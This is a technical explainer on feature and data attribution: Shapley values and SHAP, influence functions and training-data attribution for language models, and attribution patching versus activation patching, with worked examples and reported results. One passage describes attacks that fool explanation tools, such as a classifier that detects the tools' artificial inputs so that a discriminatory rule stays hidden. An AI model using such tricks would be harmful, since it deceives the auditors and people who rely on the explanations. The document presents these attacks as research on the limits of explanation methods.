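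They also prove how many evaluations Adalina needs in the worst case. With 14 features and outputs between −1 and 1, the guarantee requires about 1.2 million evaluations to get the combined error of all the values below 0.1 with 95% confidence, while evaluating every set would take only 16,384. For small games, the measured errors are therefore a much better guide to Adalina's accuracy than the guarantee.

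### What an absent feature means

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the researcher has to substitute a value for it. The marginal value function, also called interventional, keeps the present features and draws the absent ones at random from the data, without regard to the present ones. The conditional value function draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones. Researchers can also replace absent features with fixed reference values, such as zeros or averages. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

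Suppose two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, always have the same value, which is 1 half of the time, and the model outputs x1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values must sum to 0.5. The marginal value function gives x1 0.5 and x2 0. The conditional value function gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores x2, because knowing x2 reveals x1.

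The marginal answer is correct if an auditor wants to know whether changing x2 alone would change the output, and the conditional answer is correct if they want to know what they can infer about the output from x2. If a report gives only "SHAP values", the reader has to guess which version was used. Mayer and Wüthrich note that TreeSHAP, the fast method for tree models, usually gives different results from KernelSHAP, mainly because TreeSHAP uses a conditional version while KernelSHAP typically uses a marginal one.

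The marginal version's weakness is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose we change the model to add 10 whenever x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. No real input has this combination, so the model's outputs on real inputs stay the same, but the marginal Shapley values change from 0.5 and 0 to 3 and −2.5.

Slack and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They trained a classifier to tell real inputs from the artificial ones that explanation tools create. Their model then applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to artificial inputs. The tools' explanations were based mostly on outputs of the harmless rule, so they often did not show the discrimination.

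Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja showed in 2021 that more realistic replacement values make such attacks harder. In 2022, Laberge and colleagues described an attack that can make a sensitive feature look less important without changing the model. The attacker chooses the background data from which the tool draws its replacement values. Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating the conditional distributions, often with another trained model, which adds error.

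With enough evaluations, the choice of value function can easily matter more than the sampling error. For example, the banana score depended heavily on how the researchers removed a token. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such scores, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the scores.

### Whether exact values rank features correctly

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values and finds that the two almost never rank the features in the same order. Some of this mismatch may come from the value function, since the paper's exact values treat every combination of inputs as equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the exact values are misleading too.

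The standard of comparison is relevance. A set of features guarantees the prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing the prediction with as few feature changes as possible never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

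*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A model outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it, so x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25. The Shapley value of x1 is the mean of these two changes, which is 0, while the Shapley value of x2 is 0.25.

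Such cases are fairly common in small models. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) counted the inputs to two published decision trees for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. They found 151 of 768 for a medical tree and 82 of 486 for a tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe. In five further models, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The counts for the two trees cover every possible combination of feature values, so the share among real patients could be higher or lower.

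One can object that relevance and Shapley values answer different questions, but Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people read the scores as importance. They quote earlier advocates of the method who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0. They also reject the suggestion that their choice of value function alone causes the problem, because their first experiments with fixed reference values found even more problem cases.

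The objection still has some force. In the medical tree, the presence of petechiae, small spots on the skin, is enough to guarantee a certain diagnosis. One patient without petechiae got this diagnosis anyway, because of other features. Petechiae were irrelevant in this case but scored −0.143, about three times the absolute score of two relevant features. The negative score makes sense because the lack of spots made the diagnosis less likely on average. *Explainability is NOT a Game (2023)* rejects this kind of defence because the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. That is true of what would guarantee or change this particular prediction, but it is a less convincing objection when the question is how the output came to differ from the average, which is what the formula measures.

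These examples don't violate any of Shapley's axioms either. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for a feature that never changes v, and x2 in the small example does change v when x1 is unknown. The critics now blame the value function too. *The Explanation Game* (2025) advises against existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but keeps Shapley's formula and changes how the scores are defined. For instance, a set of features could have the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small example, x1 would then score 1 and x2 would score 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes changes to existing software that remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

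### When the inputs are tokens

The same formula applies to language models, but it is harder to compute because a prompt can have thousands of tokens and each evaluation is a run of the model. If each token is a player, a prompt of 2,000 tokens would take 200,000 runs at 100 evaluations per player, as in the tests of OddSHAP. If the prompt has 100 sentences, treating those as the players would reduce this to 10,000.

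Grouping tokens reduces computation, but it can also change the exact Shapley values being approximated. If features interact only in pairs, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, and the other features' values stay the same. This no longer holds when three or more features interact. In the three-feature example with the extra bonus of 6, merging features 2 and 3 into one player raises the value of feature 1 from 4 to 5, because two players now share that bonus instead of three. This is likely to matter for language models, given the strong higher-order interactions in the text classifier above.

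A token's absence is also harder to define. Deleting a token shifts the ones after it and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, while replacing it with a random token usually produces nonsense. Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly because neighbouring words depend heavily on one another. Computing the conditional version would require a second language model to fill the gaps plausibly, and the scores would then depend on that model too.

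A language model also produces text, so the researcher has to turn its answer into a number. One option is to use the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. According to *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the TokenSHAP method instead uses a fixed formula, such as the overlap in wording between two answers. A token that reverses an answer's meaning by changing only one word could then get a low score.

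Chen and colleagues use Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep in a long prompt. They train a small network to predict how useful a set of sentences is, instead of running the language model on every set. They prove that, with high probability, the total error is at most a sampling term, which shrinks as the number of sampled orderings of the sentences grows, plus twice the network's largest error on any set. The error is doubled because each marginal contribution is the difference between two of the network's predictions.

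They sample 50 orders for about ten sentences. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is about half the range of possible outputs, and reducing it to a twentieth of the range would take about 4,800 orders. But if the network's largest error is a tenth of the range, the second term stays at a fifth of the range no matter how many orders they sample. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

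Shapley values have one clear advantage for text, where the same information often appears more than once. If two sentences both contain the answer to a question, removing either one barely changes the output, so a test that leaves out one sentence at a time scores both at about zero. Chen and colleagues found that this test failed on duplicated sentences. The Shapley value also includes the effect of adding each sentence when the other is missing, so each gets half the credit.

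## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

When a language model behaves badly, its developers may want to know which training examples caused it. The most direct way to find out is to compare the model with one trained without a given example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this comparison as m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D∖z)), where θ(D) is the set of weights produced by training on dataset D, z is the example, and m is a measurement of the model, such as its loss (a measure of error) on a test question. This difference is the leave-one-out effect of z. Data Shapley instead gives each example its Shapley value, which is an average of the effect of adding that example to subsets of the data of every size.

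### What exact answers would cost

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) fine-tunes GPT-2 on 4,656 chunks of Wikipedia text. Even for this small dataset, finding every leave-one-out effect would take 4,656 more training runs. Computing exact Data Shapley values would take one run for each of the 2^4,656 subsets, or about 10^1,401 runs.

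Retraining is also noisy, because it involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Vary and colleagues trained GPT-2 20 times on each of 400 random halves of the data. For a typical test document, the variance between runs on the same half was 0.39 times the variance between halves. A single chunk has a much smaller effect than half of the dataset does. If the effects of chunks add up, the noise in one run is about 21 times the typical effect of a chunk. Reducing the noise to the size of that effect would take about 900 runs with the chunk and 900 without it. Doing this for every chunk in the dataset would take more than four million runs.

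Averaging over runs can also hide an example's main effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An average also describes a training procedure, while developers often want to know about one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes every random choice, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. The leave-one-out effect in one fixed run and the average effect over many runs are separate ideal quantities and can differ greatly.

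### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and L(z, θ) the loss on z. Reducing the weight of z by ε changes the training objective to J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and setting ε to 1/N removes z entirely. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

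∇J(θ) − ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

The minimum moves as ε grows, but this equation continues to hold. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule gives the predicted change in m from removing z:

(1/N) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

For example, suppose a model is a single number fitted to ten data points by least squares, so it equals their mean. If the mean is 5 and one point is 14, the formula predicts that removing this point lowers the mean by 0.9. The true drop is 1, so the estimate is 10% too small. With 1,000 points, it would be only 0.1% too small.

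The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. It also assumes that training reached this minimum, and that removing one example is a small enough change for a straight-line estimate to be accurate. These assumptions hold reasonably well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Neural networks break the first two assumptions. Their loss has many minima, so a new training run can end at a different one. The loss can also be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse. Developers also often stop training before it converges. The straight-line estimate is more reasonable for removing a single example, but gets worse as more are removed.

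### Shortcuts for the inverse Hessian

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian H has about 1.5 × 10^16 entries and is far too large to invert. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix G leaves out the curvature that comes from the network's own non-linearity, so no direction curves downwards. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction, which makes the matrix invertible.

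Researchers then have to multiply the inverse by a gradient. An iterative method called LiSSA converges to the exact product, but it can take thousands of steps for each query, and stopping early has the same effect as extra damping. EK-FAC needs much less computation because it treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10^12 entries with about two million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

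EK-FAC's simplifications cause a systematic error, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that there is no simple way to reduce it with more computation. Their method starts from EK-FAC and improves the result over a few hundred iterations. On a convolutional image network, EK-FAC's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the results of retraining. The new method reached 0.6 when averaged over several trained networks. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, also found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task, even though the formula's other assumptions still fail.

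Gradient projection saves memory. Each example's gradient has one entry per model weight, so methods such as TRAK and TrackStar shorten it by multiplying it by a random matrix. For GPT-2, Vary and colleagues' version of TRAK reduces each gradient from 124 million entries to 2,048. The projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, but it adds random error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

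By 2022, several studies had found that influence functions predicted retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: influence functions describe a move away from the trained weights, while leave-one-out retraining starts again from the beginning.
- Proximity gap: damping discourages large changes to the weights.
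- Non-convergence gap: further training changes an unfinished network even if no example is missing.
- Linearisation error: the formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
- Solver error: the product with the inverse Hessian is inexact.

Without the first three parts, the target becomes the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

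where θˢ is the trained weights, f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. In other words, the PBRF describes how the finished network would change if it got worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were.

Bae and colleagues trained each network on the full dataset, then retrained it 20 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen example each time. For each example, they also continued training from the finished weights without it, and computed the PBRF. The table gives the rank correlation between the change in test loss predicted by influence estimates and the change given by each of these three methods, on images of handwritten digits.

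| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Ordinary correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. LeNet's was 0.93, far above its rank correlation of 0.52, so its estimates were probably accurate for a few large effects but ranked the small ones in the wrong order. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. In logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, all five parts were small.

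Bae and colleagues conclude that researchers had judged influence functions against the wrong ideal. With an exact solver, the influence function is the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0, so it approximates the PBRF with an error that vanishes as ε shrinks. It only correlates with the effect of retraining a neural network.

Whether the PBRF is a useful ideal depends on the question. Bae and colleagues show that it can identify mislabelled examples. But a developer may want to know whether a model would have been safe without certain data. That depends on what a new training run would produce, which the PBRF does not describe.

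The evidence that influence functions do not match retraining also has limits. With only 20 deletions, correlations as large as 0.44 in either direction can easily arise by chance, and noise in a single retraining can hide the effect of one example. Influence functions might better match an average over many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that influence functions are the limit of a method that differentiates through a long training run, under certain conditions that do not include convexity.

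### Scores on language models

Most recent tests use the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and add up the estimated effects of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' results, averaged over test queries. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The score measures rank agreement for groups of examples, so it does not show whether the estimates are the right size.

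*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrained models to compare four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. One method, Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact derivative of the result with respect to each example's weight. Another, SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates this derivative by dividing the training run into a few segments.

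| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with projected gradients | 0.184 |

In Vary and colleagues' test on GPT-2, EK-FAC scored 0.464 when averaged over ten models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its method scored only 0.11 at best on a language model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings. On Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC scored 0.97 for removing 1% of the data, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

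Noise in retraining lowers these scores, but Vary and colleagues' formula for its effect shows that noise explains little of EK-FAC's shortfall on GPT-2, where a perfect method would still score about 0.96 with five runs per subset. On a set of small images where training was much noisier, a perfect method would score only about 0.75.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method that, with a tenth of the compute, reached 39% of MAGIC's score on a model fine-tuned on children's stories.

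MAGIC also works poorly on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10^50, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth gave finite scores, but their linear datamodeling score was only 0.17–0.22, compared with 0.86–0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a larger model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) similarly finds that errors in related methods depend on the learning rate and the length of the run.

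Even an accurate ranking for one run may not apply to the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations of at most 0.09 with the old ones. At 0.09, two independent rankings would each have to be averaged over about 90 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9. Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. The model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were deleted from one stage of training, but solved 148 when the same amount of random data was deleted.

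### When examples repeat the same fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents stated each fact. They checked whether each method ranked those documents above the others. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Simple keyword matching did well throughout, although the invented names made matching easier.

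Part of the problem was the choice of loss. The gradient of the usual loss on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so the gradient almost vanishes for a fact the model has learned well. Using log-odds instead removes this factor. Combining this change with a score based only on each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

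However, a low score for a repeated fact may be correct. If 50 documents teach the same fact, the true leave-one-out effect of each is probably close to zero, as with duplicated sentences in a prompt. Data Shapley would instead divide the credit among the documents.

### Data Shapley in large datasets

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens to the exact Shapley value of one player's data as the number of players, I, grows. If each player contributes one example, I is the size of the dataset. Adding an example to k others changes the average of the data by roughly 1/k, so its effect on performance is about c/k, where c depends on how the example differs from the rest. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so it is approximately

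c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

This shrinks like log I / I. With c = 1, the value is about 0.0075 for I = 1,000 examples and 0.000014 for a million. If an estimator's error is 1/√I, the error falls from 0.032 to 0.001 over that range, but relative to the true value it grows from about 4 times to about 70 times.

Tamine and colleagues guarantee that the relative error of sampled Shapley values vanishes, even in the worst case, provided that the number of sampled orders grows faster than I²/(log I)², where I is the number of players (here, training examples). For a million examples, that expression is about five billion. Sampling did better than this in their simulations with up to 3,500 players, because contributions to large subsets vary less. They measured the error against the formula because computing exact values was infeasible.

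The formula also shows that Data Shapley depends heavily on small subsets. With a million examples, about half of the sum comes from subsets of at most 1,000. A language model trained from scratch on 1,000 documents would be barely usable, so half of an example's value could reflect its effect on models that nobody would deploy.

The proof assumes that performance depends smoothly on the average features of the data. Under this assumption, a large dataset gives no better performance than a small one with the same mix of examples, whereas language models generally improve with more data. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover performance measures defined by complex training procedures, so the exact rate may differ for language models. The problem with absolute errors is more general, since leave-one-out effects also tend to shrink as datasets grow.

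## Measuring the effect of one component inside a network

A language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find out which attention heads produce this answer, researchers can change one head at a time and see how the output changes. This technique, activation patching, requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all of these effects at once, much as influence functions estimate the effects of training examples. Researchers can check any one estimate against the exact effect with a single run, so they know more about the errors of attribution patching than about those of most other proxies.

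### One run per component, or one gradient for all

The researcher first chooses a contrast prompt, such as the same sentence with the names swapped, and a metric M, which turns the model's output into one number. For the sentence about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI), the metric is usually the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the contrast prompt. Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt, replaces a with a + δ and lets the later layers recompute. The true effect is

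Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Measuring the effect of each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 is easy. But researchers may also want the effect of each neuron at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-token pairs in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces M with its tangent at a:

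Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Running the model on both prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, gives every ∇M(a). The error is

E = Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the component's activation. The remainder depends on how much the curvature changes between a and a + δ.

For example, suppose M is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the activation moves from 4 to −4. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018, so the true effect is −0.964. At 4 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0177. Multiplying this slope by the change of −8 gives a first-order estimate of −0.141, about a seventh of the true effect. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.0170) × 64 = −0.545. Adding this term brings the estimate to −0.686,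 which is still 29% too small.

The first-order estimate from attribution patching can also be too large in magnitude, so it does not bound the true effect. If the activation moves from 0 to −4, the true effect is −0.482, but the estimate is −1 because the curve is steepest at 0.

### Early comparisons and AtP*

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods on the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. Attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

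That reading of the slope is doubtful. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope so close to the correlation means that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, so the low slope would mostly reflect weak agreement, with errors in both directions. The largest outliers were still overestimates, because the metric levelled off as the activation approached its contrast value.

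Despite the weak agreement, ranking connections by their attribution scores recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, it did so better than Conmy and colleagues' automated method, which uses activation patching.

Syed and colleagues also show that attribution patching fails completely when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where all its gradients are zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates every component's effect as zero, whatever the true effect is.

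Researchers often rank components by attribution patching and then check the top of the list with activation patching. The check removes components whose effects attribution patching overestimated, but it misses important components far down the list. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of these false negatives.

One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from one token with keys from others. When only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of how well it matches the query. A weight close to 0 or 1 lies on a flat part of that curve, where the gradient is small and can miss the effect of a large change. An improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two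 runs of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

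In tests on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the gradient-free alternatives, and AtP* usually improved on it. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The researchers tested how well each method ranked components, but not whether the estimated effects were the right size.

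AtP* can still miss components with large effects. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of components and use the results to calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect among components that AtP* did not rank near the top. This works well only if the effects within a group are roughly additive.

The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.089 with activation patching, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

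### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from the network's later layers rather than from the patched component's own non-linearity. They compared the curvature of each neuron's activation function (the local curvature) with the curvature of the metric, which depends on everything between the neuron and the output. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

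The paper's own correction adds ½ δᵀHδ, calculated through the whole network. This doesn't require the full Hessian, because the dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and differentiating it with δ held fixed gives Hδ. For large changes, the method divides the move from a to a + δ into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each one. If the metric is smooth enough, the remaining error is at most a constant divided by K², so the multi-step estimate is an approximation in the strict sense. In the logistic example, five steps give −0.979, which is 1.5% too large.

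Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of their results. The contrast prompt for the factual task replaces one token with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
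| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by 82% for IOI but by only 8% for factual questions. The 82% reduction was the largest among the models with at least eight billion parameters. A single step more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the activations moved too far for one quadratic curve to fit.

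It is unclear why so much error remains on factual questions. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a to a + δ, and it should also converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On a smaller Gemma model, its error with ten steps was 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction's 40.7%. Either the metric changes too sharply along the path for ten steps to capture, or part of the error has another source.

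### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also propose a score to show which estimates need correcting:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

This score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a score near or above 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the logistic example, the score is 0.545/0.141 = 3.86. The actual error is 5.82 times the estimate, so the score correctly indicates a large error but understates its size because it leaves out the remainder.

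The same happened with a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. Its true effect on IOI was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, and the estimate's actual error was 3.4 times the estimated effect. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components tested. It caught 89% of the estimates with large errors (more than 50%), but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had large errors, so a flagged estimate was more than twice as likely to have one as an estimate chosen at random. Among estimates that scored below the threshold, only about 3% had large errors.

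The difference between the score and the relative error has a proven bound, but the bound depends on how fast the curvature changes between a and a + δ. Zhang and Wang estimated that rate from three points on the path. The resulting bound on the error after correction held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, so it is not guaranteed to hold in practice.

Calculating the score requires the second-order term, and the one-step correction needs nothing else. Flagging components therefore saves work only if the next step, such as a multi-step correction, takes more computation.

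### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang, Minxing Zheng and Wang later took a different approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). They used activation patching on a small sample of components to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the errors being systematic. In roughly half of the cases they examined on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

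For a single prompt, GUIDED-AP measures the exact effects of 256 neurons in a layer. It picks 64 of them at even intervals from a ranking by estimated effect, and the other 192 are those with the largest remaining estimates. It adds the median error of the 64 to every estimate that it does not check. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with checking only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the reduction was 14–18%.

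The neurons used to calculate the median error have to be a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the overall error on two of three tasks.

They also compared the methods' running times on Gemma-2-9B. The table shows their results for IOI, with the error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects.

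| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Activation patching of every neuron | 0 | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact measurements of all 14,336. Patching a neuron requires only a forward run, and researchers can run many patches in a batch, whereas each Hessian-vector product also requires two backward passes. In another test, one such product took about as long as 15 exact measurements. This weakens the case for Hessian corrections for individual neurons. But the original estimates for these neurons were already accurate, so the comparison may not apply to the attention heads with large errors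 in the previous table.

A head's error also tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each of two Qwen models and three tasks, and calculated the mean error for each head they measured. They used these means to correct the heads' average estimated effects on 100 new prompts. On factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%, although the measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads. Using the measured effects directly as the averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because the effects varied more between prompts than the errors did.

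The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% for one of the two models on IOI. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts were probably not typical. Even where the correction made the effect sizes much more accurate, it did not clearly help identify the ten most important heads. Where it does help, it is worth the extra measurements only in long analyses, of roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

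### What the exact effect depends on

Even a perfect estimate of Δ applies only to one choice of contrast prompt, metric and patching direction. The patching described so far inserts an activation from the contrast prompt into a run on the original prompt. A researcher can also insert an activation from the original prompt into a run on the contrast prompt and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

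These two directions can give opposite results. If a behaviour requires both a certain head and the rest of the network to be in their original state, changing the head alone destroys the behaviour, so the head's measured effect is 1. Restoring the head alone in the contrast run does not bring the behaviour back, so its measured effect is 0. If either one is enough on its own, the results are reversed.

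*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the two directions agree on the ranking of heads. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 when the contrast prompt changed only one word, from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with a contrast prompt that differed more. It fell to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. All of these results used exact activation patching, so a better gradient estimate would not remove the disagreement.

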